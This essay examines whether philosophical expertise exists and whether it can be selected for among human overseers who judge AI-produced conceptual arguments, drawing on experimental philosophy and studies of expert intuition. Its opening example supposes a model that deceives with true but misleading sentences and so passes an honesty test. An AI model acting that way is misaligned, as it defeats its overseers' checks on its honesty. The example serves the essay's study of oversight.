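# Philosophical expertise: whether it exists, and whether an oversight process could select for it

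## What would count as philosophical expertise, and why would an overseer need it?

Philosophical expertise is the ability to judge philosophical questions and arguments better than most people can. People have long disputed whether anyone has it. Plato asked how to tell someone who knows from someone who only pretends to, and over roughly the last fifteen years experimenters have tested professional philosophers for parts of this supposed ability. The dispute now matters in practice because some researchers hope to hand much of the work on making AI safe to AI systems, and part of that work consists of arguments that no experiment or proof can check. People have to decide whether to accept those arguments, so it would help to know whether some people do this better than others.

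Suppose a company wants to know whether its newest model is honest, and an AI system designs a test. The test asks the model a few hundred questions in a neutral setting, asks them again in settings where the model would benefit from lying, and counts how often the two answers match. The AI system argues that being honest means asserting only what one believes, that the neutral answers show what the model believes, and that a model whose answers stay the same under pressure is therefore honest. The company can rerun the test and get the same score, but it can't find out by experiment whether the score measures honesty. A model that deceives people with true but misleading sentences could get a perfect score, and someone has to decide what honesty is to judge whether that counts against the test.

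That somebody is an overseer, a person whose judgement decides whether a piece of work, by a human or an AI, is accepted. The overseer's question is a conceptual one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "conceptual" for questions that have no realistically accessible answer key or widely accepted method, but on which people can still make progress by arguing. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not, since everyone knows roughly what sort of study would settle it. Many questions mix the two kinds, and one of the paper's examples, whether a formalisation faithfully represents an intuitive concept, has the same form as the honesty case.

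The main way to evaluate conceptual research is what Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls "just thinking about it". The overseer also can't just look up what specialists have established. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), a paper on the division of labour in philosophy, points out that philosophers are highly suspicious of taking one another's findings for granted, which scientists do all the time.

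Thinking about honesty often starts from a case. The overseer imagines a model that misleads with true sentences and judges at once that it is not being honest. Such a verdict, which seems right although the person has not inferred it from any stated argument, is an intuition. Philosophers test theories against verdicts on real or imagined cases, a practice they call the method of cases. *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath 2022) gives as the classic example Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which attacked the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but seem not to know. In a simple case of this kind, someone glances at a stopped clock that shows three when it happens to be three o'clock. She believes, correctly and with good reason, that it is three, but she does not seem to know it.

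The method is only as good as the verdicts, and verdicts can change for bad reasons. In a framing effect, different wording of the same facts changes the verdict. People might approve of a medical programme that "saves 200 of 600 patients" but reject one that "lets 400 of 600 patients die". In an order effect, the verdict depends on which case people read first. Someone who would normally turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one might refuse after reading about a bystander who pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

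### Four things that go by one name

A person who handled the honesty case well would be a philosophical expert in some sense, but the term has several senses. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, a paper on whether expertise can protect philosophers' intuitions from experimental doubts, criticizes the debate for being too imprecise about what expertise is. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, cites a comparison by the philosopher Julia Driver. A fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet may all be experts in a language, but nobody expects the grammarian to write good poems. Similarly, a person may know the philosophical literature, have intuitions worth trusting, judge arguments well, or reach true conclusions, and may do one of these without doing the others.

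Knowing the literature is the least disputed of them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, separates the primary questions of a field, the ones its students want answered, from secondary questions about what evidence and arguments exist and what prominent people think of them. Two scholars can both master the secondary questions and still hold opposite views on the primary ones, with one largely right and the other largely wrong. Goldman allows that both are experts in a weak sense but reserves the strong sense for the one who is right. In the honesty case, a scholar might know every definition of lying since Augustine and still approve a bad test.

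Studying philosophy does not guarantee trustworthy intuitions either. Horvath grants that professional philosophers know far more philosophy than lay people do, but denies that anything automatically follows about their verdicts on cases. The philosopher Jennifer Nado similarly argues that the analogy with science supports a default assumption that philosophers are experts in something, but not that they are experts in intuition. A chess master's feel for a position is different, because games and computers can show when it is wrong, while no computer can do that for a verdict on a Gettier case.

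Judging arguments well is a further skill, distinct from having true beliefs. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo 2025) bases its account of moral philosophers' usefulness on this distinction. A "strong" moral expert knows the correct moral theory and draws the right conclusions from it. A "weak" one knows the theories that philosophers currently take seriously and reliably works out what follows from each, without knowing which is correct. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both be excellent weak experts, even though they can't both be right. A weak expert could help the company even if she had no theory of honesty of her own. She might notice that the whole argument rests on the premise that neutral answers reveal belief, and that a model which told the same lie in both settings would pass.

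People can also reach true conclusions without arguments. In *Experts*, Grundmann cites the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who grasped the solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann then imagines Max, who cannot do any advanced mathematics but repeats whatever his friend, a world-famous mathematician, tells him. Max's answers are almost always true. Grundmann counts Ramanujan as an expert and Max as a free rider, and concludes that expertise requires more than a large stock of true beliefs. On this account, an expert has more evidence than most people, reasons from it more skillfully, and is competent enough as a result. Max's case is the important one for oversight because he is as accurate as his friend but useless as a check on that friend's answers, and an overseer who accepts whatever a trusted AI adviser recommends is in the same position.

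Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities they have. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, report a survey of more than four thousand philosophers. Almost 40% said philosophers have only superior analytical skill on moral matters, while almost 50% said they also have better knowledge of what is morally right to do. The respondents were judging their own profession, so the figures are better evidence of what philosophers claim than of what they can do.

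### Good by what standard?

The simplest standard for a philosophical judgement is truth. Goldman defines expertise by this standard, but sets a threshold. An expert must possess a substantial body of truths, and avoiding a few falsehoods that everyone else believes is not enough. The threshold matters when hiring overseers because the best candidate may still be bad at the job.

But some philosophers deny that certain philosophical questions have true answers. This denial is most familiar in ethics, but Balaguer argues in *Why the debate about composition is factually empty* that there is also no fact of the matter about whether composite objects such as tables, rocks and cats exist. If that is correct, then by the standard of truth nobody is an expert on the question, just as nobody is an expert in unicorn biology, Cholbi's example of a field with nothing to know.

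A different standard is what people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, applies this standard to the philosophy that advanced AI systems will need to do. Philosophers go back and forth between their verdicts on cases and their general principles, revising both and hoping to reach a "reflective equilibrium" in which the two fit together. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that there is often no objectively correct way to extend a human concept to unfamiliar situations, and that people may still care a great deal how it is extended. Honesty is one such concept, because AI systems will face decisions unlike any that humans have had to make honestly or dishonestly.

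An expert by this standard is someone whose verdict today matches the one that people would reach after long reflection. Someone who denies that there are philosophical truths can accept this kind of expertise. But it is relative to particular people, since different people might reach different verdicts however long they reflected, as Carlsmith acknowledges. And because nobody has finished reflecting, this standard doesn't provide known answers to check an expert's verdicts against either.

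One can also grade the reasoning without judging the conclusion. Weinstein (1993), in *What is an expert?*, treats expertise about what is the case as the capacity to give strong justifications for claims in a domain, and accepts that experts may therefore legitimately disagree. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob objects that the theory runs into trouble when utilities are infinite. If Alice had explicitly limited the proposal to finite cases, the objection would be nearly irrelevant, and a reader could see this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true, or whether moral theories can be true at all. Bina and colleagues describe similar "procedural" accounts of moral expertise, which require things like logical competence, a grasp of the concepts, command of the relevant facts and freedom from bias. They also point out that, without the claim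 that experts know more moral truths, it is hard to explain what the experts are superior in.

Quality of argument is the most usable of these standards for an overseer because it is the only one that anybody can apply now. But the company ultimately wants to know whether its model is honest, and a good argument for a wrong answer would not help with that. So the standard matters only if grading arguments well leads, more often than not, to better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues adopt this as a working thesis and support it by observing that people typically reach their philosophical conclusions by constructing and considering arguments. This support is rather weak, because it shows that people rely on arguments but not how well doing so works.

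### Existence, detection and selection

Whatever the standard, whether philosophical expertise could improve oversight depends on whether the skill exists, in the sense that some people clearly have more of it than others, whether anyone can detect who has it, and whether an institution can select for it within a budget and a deadline.

The skill might exist even if we can't tell who has it. In Plato's *Charmides*, as Goldman recounts, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Doctors can at least be judged by whether their patients recover or die, but conceptual questions have no comparable outcome to check. Reputation is a poor substitute because, as Grundmann notes, unrecognised geniuses lack it and charlatans have it. Mintz-Woo argues that even if one profession did form correct moral beliefs more often than the others, we would have no generally reliable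 way to find out which one.

Asking existing experts to identify other experts does not obviously help. Goldman describes an account by Philip Kitcher in which scientists often estimate a colleague's authority by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own. That is reasonable where competent people mostly agree, but where they don't, it selects people who agree with the rater.

Even if philosophical expertise can be detected, an institution may find it hard to select for. Colleagues who have argued with someone for ten years may know well how good she is, but a hiring committee has only a file and an afternoon. It has to rely on markers, which are observable traits or test scores that stand in for the skill, and candidates who know the markers can practise them. Goldman writes that quick, smooth replies in a debate may indicate that a speaker has mastered the subject, but that skilled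 debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Even a marker that nobody can fake does little for an institution if skilled people do not apply or the applicants hardly differ in skill.

A marker also has to measure the right thing, and reliability does not guarantee that. Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person applies it. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too much is perfectly reliable, because it gives the same person the same wrong weight every time, whoever reads the dial. Three overseers from the same graduate programme could likewise give every argument the same score and share a mistake.

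A marker's validity is how strongly it correlates with the skill it should indicate. The scale is a valid marker of weight despite its error, because the error is the same for everybody and so doesn't change how people rank. If the scale is used to find the strongest person in the room, it is just as reliable, but its validity falls to the correlation between weight and strength. A constant error therefore need not trouble an institution that only wants to rank candidates for the job of overseer. It matters a great deal once the overseer starts work, because accepting or rejecting arguments means applying a fixed bar. An overseer who is always a little too generous can rank ten arguments correctly and still wrongly accept the honesty test.

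## Why think that trained philosophers judge cases better than other people?

An institution that wants overseers with trustworthy intuitions might start with professional philosophers, since judging philosophical cases is part of their job. Whether they do this better than other people became a matter of debate in the 2000s, when experimental philosophers began to survey ordinary people about well-known thought experiments. In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) used the Truetemp case, about a man who is unaware that a change to his brain gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. People who had just read a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that he knows the temperature than people who read Truetemp first.

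Whether the man knows the temperature can't depend on what the reader was looking at a minute earlier. Results like this one led critics to challenge the method of cases, roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers use their intuitions about cases as evidence for and against theories.
2. Lay people's intuitions about such cases vary with things that have no bearing on the truth, such as the order of the cases.
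3. Philosophers' intuitions vary in the same way.
4. Intuitions that vary in this way are poor evidence.
5. So philosophers are relying on poor evidence.

Horvath points out that until about 2010 nearly all the experiments used lay people, mostly American undergraduates. The results supported the second premise, and the critics simply assumed the third. The expertise defence is the reply that this assumption is false, because training protects philosophers from the biases that affect everyone else. Horvath reviews later experiments with philosophers and calls this kind of expertise largely a myth. But the defence began as an argument about what to expect of trained people, and anyone who hires people for their training relies on some version of it.

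Horvath distinguishes two claims that a defender of philosophical expertise might make. On the "immunity model", philosophers' intuitions are less sensitive to bias than other people's. On the "master model", their intuitions are far better across the board, as a chess master's are about chess. Either can be true without the other. A judge who is unaffected by how a case is worded may still be consistently wrong. Bach (2019), in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, notes that chess masters often miss the right move after working on a misleading earlier problem, although nobody doubts that they understand chess better than beginners. Immunity would be enough to answer the critics, but an institution choosing overseers would want something closer to mastery.

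### The comparison with mathematicians and physicists

Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, defends philosophers by imagining a survey in which people in a New York park say which of two series has more members, 0, 1, 2, 3, … or 1, 3, 5, 7, …. He guesses that most would choose the first. In fact the two have equally many members, because one can pair 0 with 1, 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and so on, with nothing left over. He also guesses that most students at MIT would get this right and most students at an art school would get it wrong. The natural conclusion from such results would be that the question is hard and training helps, not that mathematicians should distrust their methods.

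Ludwig says that the helpful training is partly general practice in analysis and partly familiarity with number systems. Mathematicians have the same concept of number as everyone else but are more sensitive to its structure, and Ludwig thinks the same is true of philosophers and concepts like knowledge and reference. He illustrates this with a survey about names. In the survey's story, John has heard that Gödel proved a famous theorem, but Gödel actually stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. The survey asked whom John is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel", and East Asian and Western respondents tended to give different answers. Ludwig says a philosopher of language would see immediately that the question does not distinguish the person John means to talk about from the person the name refers to in John's language. Once one separates the two, he argues, the only acceptable answer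 is Gödel.

Noticing the ambiguity is a useful skill for an overseer, but it is a skill at reading questions, and a person could have it and still judge unambiguous questions poorly. The comparison with mathematics has a similar gap. People trust mathematicians about infinite series because mathematicians can show them the pairing. Other defenders prefer a comparison with physicists, who don't revise mechanics just because many people expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving. But physicists can roll the ball and show that it doesn't. Both comparisons are good replies to anyone who infers directly from lay people's mistakes that experts make them too. They can't establish that philosophers are experts, because philosophers have no similar demonstration to settle the Truetemp case.

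Timothy Williamson thinks the burden of proof is on those who deny that trained philosophers judge cases better than other people. As Buckwalter reports in *Intuition Fail*, Williamson observes that philosophy is sociologically a fairly normal academic discipline. We usually assume that training in a discipline makes people better at its characteristic tasks, and he thinks anyone who wants to make an exception of philosophy must justify it. He adds that the critics themselves accept that a philosophical education improves informal argument and the close reading of texts, and he thinks they have given no reason to treat thought experiments differently. Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, consider this advantage doubtful enough that those who claim it owe the evidence. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, says both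 sides agree that only tests on philosophers can settle the matter.

Which side is right about the burden of proof depends on the decision being made. Philosophers deciding whether to carry on with their work can reasonably wait for evidence against their method, because abandoning it has drawbacks too. But an institution deciding whether to prefer philosophers as overseers has no existing practice to protect, so it has little reason to hire them merely because nobody has shown that they are no better than other candidates.

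### Why training might not help

Weinberg and colleagues also use psychological research on expertise to attack Williamson's presumption. They begin by pointing out that expertise is narrow. A chess master may be an ordinary poker player, and likewise someone skilled at reading texts or constructing arguments may not be skilled at judging cases. Defenders of the presumption therefore have to show that philosophers have that specific skill.

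The defender also cannot infer that philosophers judge cases better from their years of experience. In some professions, including stockbroking and clinical psychiatry, people with long experience and good credentials generally do no better than novices at important parts of their work. People in these professions tend to believe that they get enough feedback to learn from, but Weinberg and colleagues, in a passage that Bach quotes, say that many of them "are simply wrong about that". If so, philosophers' confidence in their training is weak evidence that it improves their judgment.

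They then consider what philosophical training might provide: better concepts for sorting cases, better theories to apply to them, or practical know-how in handling hypotheticals. In meteorology, livestock judging and chess, where people demonstrably become experts, trainees meet a great many cases, easy and hard, and soon find out the right answer to each. Philosophy students study a much smaller set of famous cases and get no such feedback. So Weinberg and colleagues see no good reason to believe that any of the three has made philosophers better at judging cases. And if a philosopher says that the man in the Truetemp case lacks knowledge because her theory implies it, she can't then use her verdict as independent evidence for the theory.

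This conclusion is modest, since a skill may exist without anyone having good reason to believe in it. The philosopher Steve Clarke, whose argument Bach sets out, draws a stronger one. In every profession studied where people have acquired accurate intuitions, they get clear, reliable and timely feedback. Philosophers don't get such feedback, so Clarke concludes that they very probably haven't acquired accurate intuitions.

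### When intuition becomes skilled

The psychology behind both arguments comes partly from a collaboration between Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman. Klein had spent much of his career admiring the intuitions of professionals such as fire commanders, who often hit on a good plan without comparing it with others, while Kahneman had spent much of his documenting intuitive errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) report that they had expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

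Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information provides the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers worked out the cues by interviewing the nurses about particular incidents, and some of those cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

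Recognition works only if the environment is regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes. People must also be able to learn those cues, which takes prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. An intuition feels the same whether or not these conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

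People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients, so his predictions kept coming true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that produce wrong intuitions in this way "wicked".

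Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that much of the disagreement about experts arose because researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. Cognitive psychologists, who had mainly studied static domains such as physics, rated experts more highly than decision researchers did, who had mainly studied domains involving human behaviour, such as clinical psychology. His review found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, intelligence analysts and court judges. The result for court judges should worry philosophers, since both apply contested concepts to written descriptions of cases. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some tasks well and others badly.

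| Activity | Are there regular patterns to learn? | Is feedback prompt and clear? | How good are the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes. The rules are fixed and similar positions recur. | Yes. Bad moves lose games. | Masters see promising moves immediately. |
| Weather forecasting | Yes for temperature and rain, less so for hail. | Yes. The weather arrives within days. | Very accurate on routine forecasts. |
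| Clinical psychology (predicting behaviour) | Only weak ones. | Often late, sparse and ambiguous. | Simple formulas usually match or beat them. |
| Philosophy (judging cases) | Disputed. | No outcome ever arrives. Colleagues respond. | No agreed way to measure it. |

Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that weather forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately and agreed closely with one another, and that performance varied far more between tasks than between forecasters. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies of clinical prediction, most of them in psychology and medicine, in which mechanical rules beat the professionals in 63, roughly tied with them in 65, and lost in 8. These figures show that people with years of practice can still predict much less accurately than is possible. They don't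 show that clinical training is useless, because a clinician who loses to a formula may still be better than a novice.

Philosophy provides poor feedback, but whether it offers regular patterns is harder to say. On Ludwig's account it does, because people learn to use a word like "know" by applying it and being corrected. This gives them an implicit grasp of when the word applies, which thought experiments then draw out. But lay people get this training too, and it consists of everyday uses, which are very different from cases about altered brains and stolen proofs. De Cruz, in *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*, similarly traces many philosophical intuitions to spontaneous thought processes that develop early in life, though practice also contributes. She describes philosophers as experts at eliciting intuitions, but someone can be very good at designing a case that brings out an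 intuition without being especially good at judging the case. And if a concept has no settled application to a strange new case, practice will not reveal one.

Bach objects that the psychological studies concern the wrong sort of task. Most of the tasks for which researchers have shown that direct feedback matters involve predicting events, intervening in them, or sorting things into existing categories. Philosophers with rival theories of knowledge don't predict different events, so a stockbroker's failures may reveal little about them. This weakens Clarke's argument, which generalizes from forecasters and clinicians to philosophers. But the objection applies better to philosophers' theories than to their verdicts about cases. Judging whether the man in the Truetemp case has knowledge means deciding whether he fits an existing category, which looks very much like one of the tasks for which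 feedback matters. Also, if we can learn little about philosophers from other professions, then the successes of chess players and meteorologists don't support the claim that philosophers have expertise either.

### Could colleagues or counterexamples supply the feedback?

Philosophers get a great deal of criticism. Students hear at once when a seminar finds their verdict absurd, and referees continue to criticize their verdicts throughout their careers. Clarke compares this with a nurse who suspects that a patient is about to have a heart attack. She can ask other nurses what they think, but she also finds out whether the heart attack happens, whereas a philosopher can only check a verdict against the opinions of other philosophers.

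Whether correction by colleagues teaches accuracy depends on how accurate the colleagues already are. Suppose the teachers in a department are right about 60% of hard cases and correct any student who disagrees with them. A student who learns to match them perfectly will also be right about 60% of the time, which is an improvement if she started at 50% but a decline if she started at 70%. She couldn't tell which had happened, because either way she meets fewer objections every year and grows more confident. Students who never come to share the standard verdicts may also drop out, which increases agreement in the profession without improving anyone's judgment. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, require feedback to be both immediate and accurate about relationships in the world. An apprentice astrologer can get immediate feedback from a master and still learn only to meet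 the master's standards.

Colleagues also point out when a student has misread a case, silently added a detail, or given the opposite verdict last week on a case that differs only in the names. These criticisms are more useful than colleagues' own verdicts because the student can check them herself without knowing which verdict is right. So the feedback philosophers get is probably good enough to make them read cases carefully and judge them more consistently. But it may teach them little more than conformity about which verdicts to give. The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff, in a post about his book *Forming Impressions*, describes much of philosophy as philosophers talking one another into what they consider better intuitions. Whether the new intuitions are in fact better depends on the quality of those discussions.

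Counterexamples test theories against intuitions, so they give philosophers little feedback on whether the intuitions are accurate. Many philosophers rejected the traditional analysis of knowledge, for example, because it conflicted with their intuitions about Gettier's cases. Someone with poor intuitions would reject true theories in the same way and feel that the method was working. When a verdict conflicts with a well-supported theory, a philosopher can tell that something has gone wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which of the two to give up.

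Bach suggests another source of feedback in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, which defends philosophers' theories rather than their intuitions. He proposes that theorists learn from signs of success they can see from the armchair, such as whether a theory is simple and whether it unifies things that had seemed unrelated. This would help if simple, unifying theories of knowledge or morality tend to be the true ones, which is itself a contested philosophical question. A theorist can also always make a theory simpler by ignoring the awkward cases.

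### Skill in reasoning instead

The defender can also give up the claim that philosophers have special intuitions and argue instead that they reason better. This is compatible with Nado's view that philosophers are probably experts in something, though not in intuition. Rini develops a version of this argument by distinguishing the claim that philosophers have better intuitions than other people from the claim that they make better use of the intuitions they have, for instance by discarding the ones that look distorted. If an experiment shows that a philosopher's first reaction shifts with the order of cases, that counts against the first claim but not the second.

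Rini takes her model of good use from John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed that moral theorists rely only on "considered" judgements. A considered judgement is made with attention to the facts of the case, feels certain, stays stable over time and between judges, and isn't derived from a theory. These criteria would filter out many fleeting reactions. But Kahneman and Klein's evidence makes certainty a doubtful criterion, and judges who trained together may agree because of that training. Rawls also wanted the cases to be fairly easy and of a kind likely to come up in ordinary life. An overseer can't keep to such cases if she has to decide whether a machine that misleads people with true sentences is honest. Rini accepts that the defence would be in trouble if philosophers were bad at telling when they have reached a considered judgement.

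Still, reasoning is a more plausible skill for philosophers to have acquired, because some of the feedback on it is good. When a student argues invalidly, her teacher can describe a situation in which her premises are true and her conclusion is false, and she can see the mistake without taking anyone's word for it. Teachers have no comparable way to show her whether a premise is plausible, so philosophers may well be better at spotting invalid arguments than implausible premises.

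In one of Ludwig's examples, an argument corrects the intuitions of professional philosophers. A healthy man hears the telephone and walks across the room to answer it. In the 1950s quite a number of philosophers thought it wrong to say either that he tried to walk across the room or that he didn't, because people talk of trying only when there is some difficulty. Brian O'Shaughnessy argued against this by adding an observer who has good reason to think that the man will fail. The observer doesn't know that the man will get across, but does know that he is trying. Since the observer's doubts change nothing about the man, he must have been trying in the original story too. According to Ludwig, philosophers now widely accept this. If they are right, the earlier philosophers' training had not given them the correct intuition.

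Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch deny the first premise of the experimental challenge. On their view, as Horvath presents it, philosophers don't use intuitions about cases as evidence. Cappelen and Deutsch examined philosophical texts in detail and concluded that philosophers generally argue for their verdicts. Gettier's paper fits this description. In one of its cases, Smith believes that the man who will get a certain job has ten coins in his pocket, because he expects Jones to get the job and has counted Jones's coins. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. Gettier argues that Smith doesn't know, since the coins in Smith's pocket make the belief true, but Smith based it on the coins in Jones's.

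A critic can ask why anyone should accept that reason. Perhaps it persuades us only because we already have the intuition that a belief which is true by luck isn't knowledge, in which case the argument still rests on an intuition, now about a premise instead of the verdict. This seems right for at least some arguments, since reasons have to stop somewhere. But even then the argument gives a reader more to examine than the verdict alone. She can look for other cases in which luck doesn't seem to destroy knowledge, or ask whether Smith's evidence was as good as Gettier needs it to be. Irikefe (2022), in *The epistemology of thought experiments without exceptionalist ingredients*, sees the main contribution of Cappelen, Deutsch and Williamson as the idea that judging thought experiments is continuous with inquiry elsewhere, and so needs no special faculty. Horvath, who defends the objection,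 also recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts, even when their intuitions are strong.

If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, an institution should look for people who can identify which features of a case support a verdict and who notice when that support is weak, rather than people whose immediate verdicts match those of professional philosophers. Experiments on intuitions would then provide little evidence for or against anyone's having this skill, and the claim that philosophers are better at it would need its own evidence. A test of the skill would also have to avoid rewarding fluency, because an articulate person can find reasons for whatever verdict she started with. One safeguard would be to test whether candidates can tell good arguments from bad ones for verdicts they reject.

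## Do order and wording change philosophers' verdicts?

The critics' third premise was that philosophers' intuitions vary with irrelevant things just as lay people's do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this twice. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), they changed the order in which people read moral cases. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they also changed the wording and made half of the participants stop and think. Both times, the philosophers' verdicts on cases shifted about as much as everyone else's.

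### The same two cases in a different order

The best-known cases in these studies come from the trolley problem. In Switch, someone can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into its path. Most people think Push is worse. The usual justification, which many philosophers reject, is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. Killing the man in Push is a means because his body stops the boxcar, while the death in Switch is a side effect because diverting the boxcar would save the five even if the sidetrack were empty.

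The 2012 study used two other types of case. In the moral luck cases, one drunk driver hits a tree and another, who drove just as badly, hits a girl. In the cases about actions and omissions, one person snatches a life vest from someone who is drowning, while another fails to offer his own. The question in each pair is whether the difference between the cases matters morally. If a philosopher has a settled answer, the order in which she reads the cases should not affect whether she rates them alike.

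Participants rated each case on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers, mostly from ranked PhD-granting departments, with academics in other fields and with non-academics. They also looked separately at 91 philosophers who had a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics. The table gives the percentage of each group who gave Switch and Push the same rating.

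| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The shift was 19 percentage points for philosophers and 16 for other academics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shift happens because people have firmer views about Push than about Switch. People who read Push first call it bad, notice how similar Switch is, and call that bad too. People who read Switch first tend to call it acceptable but still don't accept pushing the man, so they rate the two differently. The order effects for the other types of case were also about the same size in all the groups.

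A shift of 19 points means that at least 19% of the philosophers would have changed their minds about whether the cases are alike if they had read them in the other order. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Still, these numbers are compatible with most philosophers having stable verdicts.

At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing a death as a side effect. Anyone who answered "worse" counted as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who read Switch before Push endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the experimenters also ordered the moral luck cases to push people the same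 way, 70% endorsed the doctrine in one arrangement and 28% in the other. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not depend on the order of the cases in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't see how the abstract question related to the boxcar cases. If so, the philosophers' training did help them understand how cases bear on principles, but through that understanding the distortion in their verdicts about the cases also affected their views of the principle. He concludes that philosophical skill shows up here mostly as "skill in choosing principles to rationalize" verdicts that have other causes.

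Jeremy Pierce, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, suspected that fitting principles to verdicts might be a perfectly good method. Some philosophers hold that we should start from judgements about cases and look for the principle behind them, and on that approach a person's principles will follow her verdicts. Schwitzgebel replied that the trouble is the influence of factors that the philosophers themselves would not accept as reasons. Both can be right, since a sound way of getting from verdicts to principles will still give bad principles if the verdicts are bad. If the order of cases influenced an overseer in this way, it would be worse than an open contradiction, because her verdict and principle would agree and readers of her report would have no reason to suspect that either depended on which case she had read first.

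### Time to think, and a change of wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the 2015 study to give expertise the best chance of showing an effect. They recruited 497 philosophers with graduate degrees, 94% of whom had PhDs in philosophy, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch and either Push or a new case called Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. In Drop, as in Push, someone uses the victim as a means, but without physical contact.

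Half of the participants, picked at random, were instructed to reflect before each answer by considering arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. They saw the question only after a 15-second delay. A philosopher who read Switch under these instructions could easily guess that a case like Push was coming.

This didn't make verdicts depend any less on the order. Across all participants, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first and 4.2 (just on the bad side of neutral) when it came second, on a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad. Participants rated Push and Switch alike 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when Push did. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. People in the reflection group took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case, and were less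 likely to rate the pair alike (39% against 54%), so thinking longer did change their verdicts.

Next came a test of wording, based on a famous problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, traces the term "framing effect" to their work. In the version that Schwitzgebel and Cushman used, a disease threatens to kill 800 people, and the participant must choose between two programmes:

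- The safe programme saves 200 people.
- The risky programme has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody.

Other participants read the same problem in terms of deaths. Under the safe programme, 600 people die. Under the risky one, there is a 1/4 chance that nobody dies and a 3/4 chance that all 800 die. A second problem, about a nuclear meltdown, had the same structure with 600 people and chances of 1/3 and 2/3. Each participant read one of the two problems in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

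Among philosophers, 79% of those whose first problem was about deaths chose the risky programme, compared with 32% of those whose first problem was about lives saved. A reasonable person might prefer either programme, since both save 200 people on average. But the two versions offer the same options, because if 200 of 800 people survive, 600 die. The philosophers were assigned a version at random, so the two groups should have chosen the risky programme about equally often. The gap of 47 points means that at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other wording. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%, a gap of 40 points.

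### Could expertise have helped a little?

Two groups can both show a framing effect and still differ in its size, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the difference directly. They predicted each person's choice from the wording, whether the person was a philosopher, and an interaction term that combines the two. The first term measures the average effect of wording. The second measures whether philosophers take more or fewer risks overall (they took slightly fewer). The interaction term measures whether wording affects philosophers more or less than other people. If expertise protects people from framing effects, wording should affect philosophers less.

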